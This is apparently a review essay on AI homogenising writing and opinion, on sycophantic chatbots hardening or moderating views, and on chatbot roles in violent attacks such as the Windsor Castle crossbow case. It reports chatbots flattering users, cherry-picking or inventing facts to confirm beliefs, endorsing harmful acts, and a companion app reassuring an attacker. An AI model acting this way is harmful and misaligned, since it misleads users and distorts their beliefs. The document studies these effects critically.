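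The headline result is a 21–50% fall in variation. Across the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text in the main results, variation fell significantly in ten and rose in one, when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The meaning seems to have survived, because 87% of the rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 with their originals. That figure also needs a baseline, but the examples in the paper support it. In every version of one story, a prisoner still struggles against leather straps, though the prose is smoother.

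In the other part, the researchers followed 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts, month by month from 2018. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variation in complexity declined in all three. In the abstracts, it was already declining before the release, and then declined nearly three times as fast.

Much else changed after 2022, so the researchers also tested whether the share of texts that appeared to be AI-written predicted later falls in variation. It did for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because the calculation uses the AI share in each of the previous 20 months, and the data cover only 24 months after ChatGPT's release. All three results are also limited because a growing share of mostly AI-written texts makes the average text more uniform, even if everyone who still writes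 unaided writes exactly as before.

### Does the likeness last when the AI has gone?

To find out whether people themselves have changed, researchers have to test them without AI, as in tests of unaided reasoning. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that ran the fractions experiments) reports an experiment of this kind with 61 students. On the first day, everyone thought up unusual uses for an object and proposed product improvements without AI. For the next five days, 31 students did such tasks with ChatGPT and 30 without it. Everyone worked without AI on day 7 and again on day 30, when they had to think of uses for a sponge.

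At the start, answers were about equally similar in both groups (0.35 and 0.36). During the five days, similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.59 in the ChatGPT group and from 0.30 to 0.48 in the other group. On day 30 it was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the rest, which the researchers report as a statistically significant difference. They conclude that ChatGPT's boost to creativity disappeared once people stopped using it, but their answers remained more alike.

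This is the most interesting result in the field, but the evidence for it is weak. The lasting gap is only 0.06, while the group that never used ChatGPT varied by 0.18 from day to day, presumably because some objects prompt more varied ideas than others. The study had only 61 people, so a few who picked up similar habits could produce such a gap. The preprint is also inconsistent about creativity. Its text reports no difference in novelty on day 30, but a table shows a significant advantage for the former ChatGPT users.

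Even if the effect is real, students who had seen five days of ChatGPT's lists may have copied their format or remembered all-purpose uses such as "make it into art". Neither would mean their thinking had narrowed in any serious sense. A larger repeat of the study could distinguish these explanations by having people sort the answers by idea, ignoring wording, and by adding a group that spends the five days reading lists written by other students. If that group's answers became just as uniform, the cause would be shared examples and not AI.

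### Variety as something a group owns

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani give the fullest account of why homogenisation might matter. They argue that groups benefit from variety in how people reason. In one of their examples, children of the Menominee, a Native American people, often group animals by how they live together, while European-American children tend to group them by species and type. A community with both habits can notice more than a community with only one. They fear that users will adopt the common ways of writing and reasoning that chatbots favour, and that the results will then influence other people and enter the training text of later models. Groups would gradually lose the different approaches they need to solve problems.

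The argument depends on two inferences, from similar wording to similar thought and from similar thought to worse decisions. The evidence for the first is thin. When models rewrote people's texts, the style converged but the content mostly stayed the same, which is close to a counter-example. Stories written with AI ideas did converge in content, but accepting a plot is not the same as adopting a way of reasoning. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani themselves list the long-term effects on reasoning as an open question, because there is a lack of studies that follow people over time.

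To support the second step, they cite a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page and write that groups whose members reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the ablest individuals. The paper's title says only that they can. Its evidence is a mathematical model with simulated problem-solvers, which shows that such an advantage is possible but not how often it occurs among people.

When a group averages its members' estimates, however, we can say exactly what variety is worth:

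group's squared error = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

Suppose four councillors estimate how many homes a new road will affect, and the true number is 100. Working separately, they say 60, 90, 110 and 160. They are wrong by 30 on average, but their errors largely cancel, so the group's average of 105 is wrong by only 5. Now suppose they all consult the same chatbot and say 108, 110, 112 and 114. They are wrong by only 11 on average, but all four estimates are now too high, so the group's average of 111 is also wrong by 11, more than twice its earlier error. The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus the variance of those estimates. That is 1,350 − 1,325 = 25 when the councillors work separately and 126 − 5 = 121 when they use the chatbot.

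That is the strongest case for worrying about homogenisation even when AI helps each user, but it depends on the numbers. If the chatbot had drawn everyone to about 102, the council would have done better than before, with even less variety. The council does worse with the chatbot only if the chatbot's error is larger than the error left after people's separate mistakes cancel out. If the councillors all shared a misconception, their mistakes would not cancel out, and a good chatbot would help a great deal. A popular chatbot also repeats its mistakes in every council that uses it, and a second opinion from a similar model would be worth less than it seems.

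When a group is searching for a new drug or a new argument, rather than averaging its members' judgments, one person with an unusual idea may be enough. Losing rare approaches then matters more than how varied the rest are. But a team whose members share no methods or vocabulary wastes time on misunderstandings. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani acknowledge this, and cite evidence that researchers' work has the most impact when their knowledge is moderately diverse. Nobody has shown whether AI users are now on the uniform or the diverse side of that optimum.

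### Schools and newspapers standardise too

Homogenisation is much older than computers. Science News' *The golden age of language was a few thousand years ago* describes simulations in which the number of languages peaked at 20,000 to 75,000 some 1,000 to 3,000 years ago, then dropped rapidly. The timing suggests that more intensive farming and the rise of states contributed to the decline. Schools teach millions of children the same spelling and essay structure, and few people want to reverse that. A standard language can also protect people whose dialect would otherwise count against them.

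Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani answer that schools and books pass on methods that people must absorb, adapt and apply for themselves, whereas a chatbot supplies the finished reasoning. They add, correctly, that hundreds of millions of people use the same few systems. The contrast with schools is fair for someone who pastes in an answer unread, but less so for someone who argues with the chatbot or asks it for objections. Studies of homogenisation rarely separate these users.

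Writers who want to be noticed may also respond to AI by developing a more distinctive voice, since smooth prose stops being impressive once everybody can produce it. Similarly, many painters turned away from exact likenesses when photography made them cheap. For now this is a conjecture about AI, and it applies better to novelists and columnists than to people who just want to send an email.

### Similar style and similar opinion

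Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues also trained software to guess facts about writers from their texts, then tested it on versions rewritten by AI. Its accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points on average. For party affiliation, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where random guessing would get 0.49. The software also became more likely to label Republicans as Democrats. AI rewriting may therefore make a Republican's speech sound more like a Democrat's without changing the speaker's views or vote.

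The loss still matters because psychologists use such traces to study personality and to look for early signs of illness, and the traces may become less reliable. Some traces survive, such as the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism, which Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions. Some people may welcome the loss, since the same traces help employers or governments to profile people.

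Experiments in which AI changes people's opinions don't show that opinions are growing more alike. For opinions to converge, people at one end have to move further than people at the other, or both ends have to move towards the middle. A study that reports only the average shift can't detect either.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani describe a test in which GPT-3.5 answered questions on values 1,000 times. Its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures, and were closest to those of people in rich Western democracies. That is a good reason not to substitute a model for survey respondents, but the test doesn't show how using a model affects people's values.

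No study has yet shown that AI has reduced the range of political or moral opinion in a population. To show this, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions over several years, compare both the average and the spread of answers between users and non-users, and preferably assign chatbots at random. They would also have to make sure that people answered for themselves. Some respondents already have AI write their answers to open survey questions, and if that becomes common, opinion could appear to narrow even if nobody's views have changed.

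## Testing whether conversations with AI make views more extreme

A chatbot that adapts to each user could make opinions less alike by pushing people further in the direction they already lean. The most commonly suspected cause is sycophancy. To confirm it, researchers have to show that chatbots agree too readily, that people treat the agreement as evidence, and that people end up with more extreme views than they would have had without the chatbot.

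### Why training can reward agreement

Preference training rewards agreement if raters like it, and even a slight preference can matter. Suppose raters compare two equally good answers and choose the one that agrees with them 55% of the time. The scoring model learns to score agreeing answers slightly higher. A chatbot trained only to get the highest score would then agree every time, not 55% of the time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, so the real result lies somewhere in between.

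People seem to like agreement, up to a point. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated validating replies 9–15% better than disapproving ones and were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that users rated a chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable when it was more supportive than one with ordinary sycophancy. Commercial pressure may therefore not lead companies to build a chatbot that agrees with everything. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies, and all of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has shown no clear upward trend since 2024.

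Preference training is probably not the only cause, as Yang and colleagues' results on earlier stages of training suggest. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, list other possible causes. A model may treat a user's guess as a request for supporting examples, or simply continue the conversation in a way that fits what the user has written.

### How agreement could harden a view

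Suppose a woman is 60% sure that a new bypass will reduce traffic in her town. The odds that she is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. She asks a chatbot, which she believes agrees with her twice as often when she is right as when she is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, each agreement then doubles the odds:

odds after n agreements = 1.5 × 2ⁿ

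| Agreements | Odds that she is right | Her certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 | 86% |
| 3 | 12 | 92% |
| 4 | 24 | 96% |
| 5 | 48 | 98% |

Her arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the chatbot is more likely to agree with her when she is right. If it agrees with everyone, it is just as likely to agree when she is wrong, so each reply should multiply her odds by 1 and leave her confidence at 60%. Of 100 people in her position, all would be 98% certain, but only 60 would be right.

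She has also counted each reply as new evidence. If the five replies repeat one argument in different words, they should count only once, so she should have stopped at 75% even with an honest chatbot.

People can be certain of a moderate view, so certainty differs from attitude extremity. But the two often go together. Someone who becomes surer that a policy works will probably support it more strongly.

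### Simulating a long conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a simulation on this reasoning in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They use "delusional spiralling" to mean that a user grows more confident in a false belief as the conversation goes on.

The simulated user starts undecided between two claims, one true and one false. In each round she states one of them, and the more confident she is in a claim, the more likely she is to state it. The bot then draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true claim and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one. An impartial bot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports what the user just said, and invents a fact if necessary. The user assumes the bot is impartial, so each report multiplies her odds in favour of the claim it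 supports by 1.5.

Chandra and colleagues call a spiral catastrophic if the user becomes 99% confident in the false claim within 100 rounds. That level of confidence means odds of 99 to 1. To reach it, she needs to hear 12 more reports for the false claim than for the true one, which brings the odds to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. They ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial bot. They were significantly more common when 10% of the replies were sycophantic, and happened in half of the conversations when every reply was.

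Making the bot truthful reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the bot could still choose which true facts to report. When the user states the false claim, a truthful but fully sycophantic bot can report a misleading fact if at least one of the two facts is misleading, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she states the true claim, it reports a misleading fact only if both are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. While she is undecided, she therefore sees misleading facts 40% of the time, the same as with an impartial bot. But if a run of misleading facts makes her more than about 71% confident in the false claim, most of the facts she sees will support it, even though they are all true.

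The researchers also simulated a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, but were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above that, the user tended to notice the pattern and discount the replies. A truthful bot misled this user more often than one that made things up, probably because carefully chosen facts are harder to recognise as flattery.

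The remaining risk to the warned user is small. By the rules of probability, catastrophic spirals can occur in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase matters when so many people use chatbots.

Perfect reasoning from a false assumption about a source still leads to false conclusions, so *The echo chamber in your pocket*, a popular account from the United Nations University, is wrong to say that an ideal reasoner should by definition be immune to manipulation. The simulation shows that a user needn't be gullible or careless to be misled. It can't show how often people are misled, because no human took part and the researchers chose settings that seemed plausible instead of estimating them from real conversations. The simulated user also considers a single yes-or-no question,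 consults nobody else and never loses interest.

### A puzzle that people solve with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested a similar idea on people. In their mathematical model, a chatbot gives the user examples that fit the user's own theory, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. Each user becomes more confident, but on average the share of users who believe each theory stays the same. Likewise, in the bypass example, 60 people were right before they asked the chatbot and 60 were right afterwards.

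In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, though a natural guess is that they go up by two. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed further sequences, and in each of three rounds participants stated their guess and rated their confidence in it. Someone who guessed "up by two" would learn nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, whereas 2-8-14 fits only the rule and so shows that the guess is wrong.

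| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Instructed to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Instructed to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The last row is worrying because the chatbot with no added instructions produced about the same results as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Most people in every group failed to find the rule, so those who lost confidence were usually right to do so.

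A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise them enthusiastically but given no instructions about sequences. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so there is no sign that praise made matters worse. The choice of examples seems to have made people less likely to find the rule.

The study has no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have done better alone. They might not have, because psychologists have known since 1960 that people doing this puzzle tend to test sequences that fit their guess. The groups also lost people at different rates. About 16% of those who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Finally, playing three rounds of a number game for $1.10 is very different from discussing a belief that someone cares about.

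### Chatbots with instructions to agree

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on political views, from three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate the participant's view on gun control in one group and to question it in another. A third group discussed gun control with the chatbot without such instructions, and a fourth chatted with it about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their view and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

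The validating chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the questioning ones highly biased. A company that relied on its users to report bias would therefore receive reports about the questioning chatbots rather than the validating ones.

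In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main cause of the change in views, and validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the number puzzle, where examples mattered more than praise. If a company only made its chatbot less gushing, most of the effect on beliefs might remain.

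Cheng and colleagues studied personal quarrels rather than politics. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

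The best-known result, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did, seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points: 51 for the Reddit posts, 47 for the harmful acts and 48 for a third collection, of 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. It can't be an ordinary percentage increase across all the material, because the human rate for the Reddit posts is zero by design. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of the requests for advice. If the gap is in points, the models did so in about 87%, but a 49% increase would bring the rate to only 58%.

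Meng (2026), in the *Science* letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepted that the study had found a causal effect on users but questioned its methods and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. Strangers voting on Reddit may well be harsher than a friend. The 49% figure therefore shows that chatbots are more affirming than these particular people, but not how much affirmation is too much.

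Three further experiments with 2,405 people measured the effect on users. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to a validating chatbot were more convinced they were in the right than those who talked to a critical one, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, and were much the same there whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral and whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

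Because both chatbots took a side, some or all of the gap may come from the critical one making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. It is also unclear which chatbot gave better advice about the real conflicts, since each had only one side's account. In the imagined quarrels, the critical reply at least matched the Reddit readers' verdict.

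### Chatbots left to their usual behaviour

Most users never ask a chatbot to validate them, so its default behaviour matters more than how it behaves under special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found chatbots without such instructions had no effect on political attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the largest test of default behaviour.

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30. People decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and the stock market, and how much they would accept in place of a carbon offset. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone or to talk for up to four minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. One version of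 the chatbot imitated the style of ordinary products such as ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident about their leaning.

The ordinary version was sycophantic. On average, 62% of its arguments supported the person's leaning, but it still drew people's choices together. Among people who decided alone, those leaning in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the evidence for this was reasonably strong in only ten. The gap grew noticeably in only one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee.

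Before seeing the results, 82% of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push choices apart.

The most likely explanation is that people had already thought of the arguments on their own side. One participant was inclined to sign up for many paid counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that this could increase earnings, but added that repetitive work often feels longer than people expect. A single new objection may influence someone more than several familiar arguments in favour. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after they talked to the chatbot, which suggests that they had learned something. Their confidence rose too, so greater confidence after using AI is not in itself a sign of harm.

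With the extra instruction, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77% and the narrowing fell to 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across tasks, the balance of arguments predicted the effect better than flattery did, which agrees with Rathje and colleagues' third experiment. At its usual level, then, sycophancy weakened the moderating effect of the chatbot's information but didn't reverse it.

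The figure of 0.22 may be somewhat too high. Three of the decisions had only two options, and someone who has chosen one extreme can move only towards the other. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choices for those three decisions, the narrowing fell to 0.13. That is small by the usual standards, but still in the opposite direction from what most of the experts expected.

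### Chatbots that argue back

In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that questioned people's views made those views less extreme and less certain. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* wrongly reports that these chatbots did not reduce extremity. It correctly reports that people enjoyed them less and were less willing to use them again, which makes them hard to sell.

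*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, reports a similar reduction in two experiments with 1,035 people in the United States. A chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini argued against each participant's most polarised view on subjects such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than people who had a pleasant chat about a non-political subject. Counterarguments from a chatbot that also acknowledged the participant's points and asked questions made people feel warmer towards those who disagreed with them, more aware of the limits of their knowledge and more willing to talk to opponents again.

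This kind of depolarisation is hard to distinguish from persuasion. Someone at the end of a scale who hears arguments for the other side can only stay there or move towards the middle. The same chatbot could make a moderate person more extreme if its operator chose a different position for it to argue for. Hruschka and Appel also point out that moderation is not always desirable, for example when one side of a dispute holds racist views.

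People's dislike of the other party can change even when their opinions don't. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. The chatbot posed as a supporter of either the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured affective polarisation as the gap in warmth towards the two parties, which averaged 47.5 points beforehand. The comparison group talked to a supporter of their own party who agreed with them. After the conversations, the gap was 5.3 points smaller than in that group among people who talked to a supporter of the other party who agreed with them, and 3.1 points smaller among people who talked to a supporter of their own party who disagreed.

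The larger reduction came mostly from warmer feelings towards the other party, and the smaller one mostly from colder feelings towards the participant's own party. Every participant had a political conversation, so some of the difference could be because the fellow partisan who agreed with them made their feelings worse. When the researchers asked again at least a month later, the differences in warmth were no longer statistically significant.

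People's positions on the issue did not shift measurably in any group, whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed. The way Kim and colleagues measured those positions may explain the apparent conflict with the other two studies. They asked people how much they agreed with a summary of a statement they had just written themselves. Most people presumably agreed strongly from the start, which would leave little room for their agreement to increase.

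### Opinions, decisions and repeated use

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in the chatbots' instructions. Chatbots told to validate users make political views more extreme, and those told to argue back usually make them less extreme. Chatbots given neither instruction have shown no effect on political views and a moderating effect on everyday decisions. The main exception is the number puzzle, where an ordinary chatbot did badly. It controlled nearly all the evidence people saw and rarely showed them a sequence that would have proved them wrong. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, by contrast, 38% of the chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning.

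The subject may matter too. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control, so a chatbot can tell them little that is new, whereas few people have thought about how many counting tasks they would be willing to do. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer, so a simple division between opinions and decisions doesn't fit the data. But none of their tasks touched on a person's party or self-image, as abortion or a family quarrel can, and they warn that sycophancy may do more harm on such subjects.

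The biggest gap in the evidence is that most of the experiments consisted of only a few minutes' conversation. By contrast, the woman in the bypass example became certain by asking repeatedly, and Chandra and colleagues simulated 100 rounds. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had six or seven conversations in about an hour, and the moderating effect was no weaker in the later tasks. Participants who used AI at least weekly outside the experiment also moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less. Both findings are mildly reassuring, but each conversation was about a new subject. They don't cover the more worrying case, in which someone returns to one subject for weeks with a chatbot that has stored what they believe.

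The closest test of long-term use is *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues. Their five studies, with 3,075 people, include one that lasted three weeks. They conclude that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships. That is a reason to take repeated use seriously, but it provides little evidence about political or factual beliefs. To test effects on those beliefs, researchers would have to give people chatbots with different degrees of sycophancy for months and ask about the same beliefs throughout.

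Records of real conversations can show what happens outside experiments. In 2026 Anthropic studied such conversations for signs of "disempowerment", which includes cases where AI distorts a user's beliefs. According to Particle.news's summary, the research on this found that the risk in each chat is low but the total harm is large. As a hypothetical example, if one conversation in 10,000 seriously distorted a belief, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 10% chance of at least one such conversation in that year.

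That calculation assumes that everyone runs the same risk in each conversation, which is unlikely. The dangerous conversations may be concentrated among a few people who keep returning to the same belief, which would make their risk much higher and the typical user's much lower. A transcript also can't show what the user would have believed without the chatbot. If someone starts and ends a conversation with the same false belief, the chatbot may have strengthened it or only failed to correct it.

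## Judging whether an AI helped to radicalise someone

Radicalisation is too rare for a short experiment to detect, so the debate relies heavily on a few violent cases in which the attacker had used a chatbot. Chatbot use alone is weak evidence that the chatbot helped to radicalise the attacker, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and some of them would have become violent anyway.

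### Questions to put to a case

1. Did the extreme belief, or the wish to attack, come before the AI use? Dated purchases, searches and messages are better evidence than a person's later account of what changed them.
2. Did the AI supply the belief, strengthen one that the person already held, or only help with a plan? Help with a plan can be just as deadly, but it isn't radicalisation, and the remedy is different.
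3. What other influences were present, such as illness, isolation, a grievance, friends or extremist websites?
4. Who is making the claim? A judge who has heard both sides is a better source than an attacker's manifesto or a complaint in a lawsuit.

### Windsor Castle, 2021

The best-documented case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail. Police arrested him in the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, when he was 19. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. After hearing psychiatric evidence over six days, the judge gave a detailed chronology in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023).

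| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms the plan to kill the Queen |
| February to April | He applies to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, in some cases to get closer to the royal family |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and names his companion Sarai |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin |
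| 11 December | Sarai replies that his purpose is to live |
| 22 December | He asks whether he could act earlier than planned, and Sarai reassures him |
| 25 December | Police arrest him |

Chail intended to act before he joined Replika, even by the shortest of his varying accounts of how long he had been planning. He told one psychiatrist that it was two to three months and another that he had formed the plan in early 2021. His journal, parts of which he may have rewritten, dated the plan to his school days. According to Gizmodo, prosecutors claimed that he had not decided to act until he told the chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with his buying the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined.

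Sarai does seem to have strengthened Chail's intention. Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether he was psychotic both thought that the chatbot might have encouraged him. Chail said that the prospect of being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motive. However, he also told police that he gave himself up because he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this.

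Many other things influenced Chail. Hilliard concluded that by December he was psychotic, depressed and probably autistic. He was also lonely, had failed to get into the police or the forces, and was angry about the 1919 massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar. He had seen and heard imaginary companions since childhood. But Hilliard found that mental illness did not produce the idea of killing the Queen, because Chail had it before he became psychotic. Chail received a nine-year sentence. The chatbot reinforced his existing plan during the last 23 days of that plan, and nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

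### Pirkkala, 2025

On 20 May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. Yle's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder* reports that a court convicted him of three attempted murders but imposed no punishment because a psychiatric evaluation had found him not criminally responsible. The public health authority ordered involuntary treatment.

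The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* (2026) separates two kinds of evidence about the boy's use of AI. On the day of the attack, news reports described a manifesto in which he apparently claimed to have used ChatGPT while planning the attack. Later reports from the court case said police had found hundreds of AI searches, some about earlier school shootings. The searches are the stronger evidence because they don't depend on what the boy chose to tell a newspaper.

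*Prompted to Harm* (Solea, 2025), a short analysis published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), examines the boy's manifesto. He wrote that he had prepared for six months, wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", and had planned at least one attack before. Solea sees echoes of the misogynist "incel" movement in the document, but reports no known link between the boy and incel forums or any extremist ideology.

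The public evidence therefore suggests that AI helped with a plan. It does not show that AI supplied or strengthened an extremist belief, and it is unclear whether the boy had one. Solea also points out that the chatbot may have written some of the manifesto, including its references to existentialism, and that no tool can reliably identify those parts. Investigators used to treat a manifesto as a guide to its author's beliefs, but they can no longer be sure that the ideas in it are the author's own.

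### Tumbler Ridge, 2026

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school. OpenAI has disclosed that it had banned the attacker from ChatGPT before the attack. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that OpenAI did not alert the police because it judged that the conversations did not show "credible and imminent planning". After the ban, the attacker opened a second account.

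Many of the other claims are only allegations in lawsuits. The family of a wounded child alleges that ChatGPT gave the attacker "information, guidance, and assistance" and acted as a trusted confidant. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, summarises further allegations that several employees recommended contacting the police, that OpenAI's leaders chose to close the account instead, and that ChatGPT's memory feature tracked the attacker's grievances for months. Teachers and students who survived allege that the company knew about the planned attack (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the number of claims at 37. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting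 lawsuits*, 2026).

These allegations concern two different failures, only one of which would be a case of radicalisation. ChatGPT could have radicalised the attacker by deepening a grievance, whether or not anyone at OpenAI had read the conversations. OpenAI could also have been wrong not to warn the police, even if ChatGPT had no influence on what the attacker believed.

Outsiders would need the chat history to judge whether ChatGPT helped to radicalise the Tumbler Ridge attacker. British Columbia, which is also suing OpenAI, says the company refused to hand it over (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI's systems reportedly flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. If so, the attacker was discussing violence with ChatGPT by then, but that doesn't show where the idea came from.

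### Could extremists build a chatbot to recruit people?

Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the UK government, warned in a July 2025 report to Parliament about the "terrorist chatbot", which extremists create to draw people into their beliefs. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) describes his evidence, which included the popularity of sexual chatbots and his own tests of Character.ai, an app on which users create AI characters. He found a supposed Islamic State commander there that glorified the group and tried to recruit him. He then made an Osama bin Laden character, which readily expressed extremist beliefs.

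Allen takes the warning seriously but considers the evidence thin. The popularity of romantic chatbots is weak evidence of demand for terrorist ones. Someone seems to have made the commander as satire or a tasteless joke, and there is little evidence that any terrorist chatbot exists. Such a chatbot couldn't yet seek out recruits at scale, so people would have to find it and keep talking to it. But criminals have already built chatbots for fraud, and Allen thinks a capable terrorist group could do something similar.

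*Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?* reports a more systematic test. Character.ai blocked the researchers from creating a bin Laden character, which suggests its safeguards had improved since Hall's experiment. They did create one based on Sayyid Qutb, a thinker whose writings militant groups often use. It defended Islamism, the political ideology of organising society by Islamic principles, but rejected jihadism. So did every other AI system they tested, including five made for Muslim users. The researchers asked neutral questions without follow-ups, so their results apply to a curious beginner and not to someone determined to get a different answer.

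### Could an ordinary chatbot do it by accident?

A second article, *You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025), argues that vulnerable people using ordinary chatbots are the more likely danger in the near term. Allen compares them with John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan to impress an actress from the film *Taxi Driver*. Many other people watched the film without harming anyone. Unlike a film, which is the same for every viewer, a chatbot can adapt to a user's fantasy and affirm it.

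Allen expects such cases to remain very rare. Extremists have used chatbots to plan several attacks, but Allen counts only Chail's as a confirmed case in which a chatbot contributed to political radicalisation. In the other possible case, a 17-year-old in France accused of preparing a jihadist attack claims that ChatGPT partly radicalised him. A defendant has a reason to blame a chatbot, so his claim needs checking against his conversations with it.

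Varga, also writing for GNET, proposes five ways in which an ordinary chatbot could speed up radicalisation:

- It agrees with grievances that friends or relatives would challenge.
- The user becomes emotionally attached to it.
- Each extreme statement that goes unchallenged makes the next one seem more normal.
- The conversations are private, so nobody notices and intervenes.
- The chatbot reflects the user's own language and reasoning, so the resulting beliefs feel like the user's own. That would make it harder for a deradicalisation programme to discredit their source.

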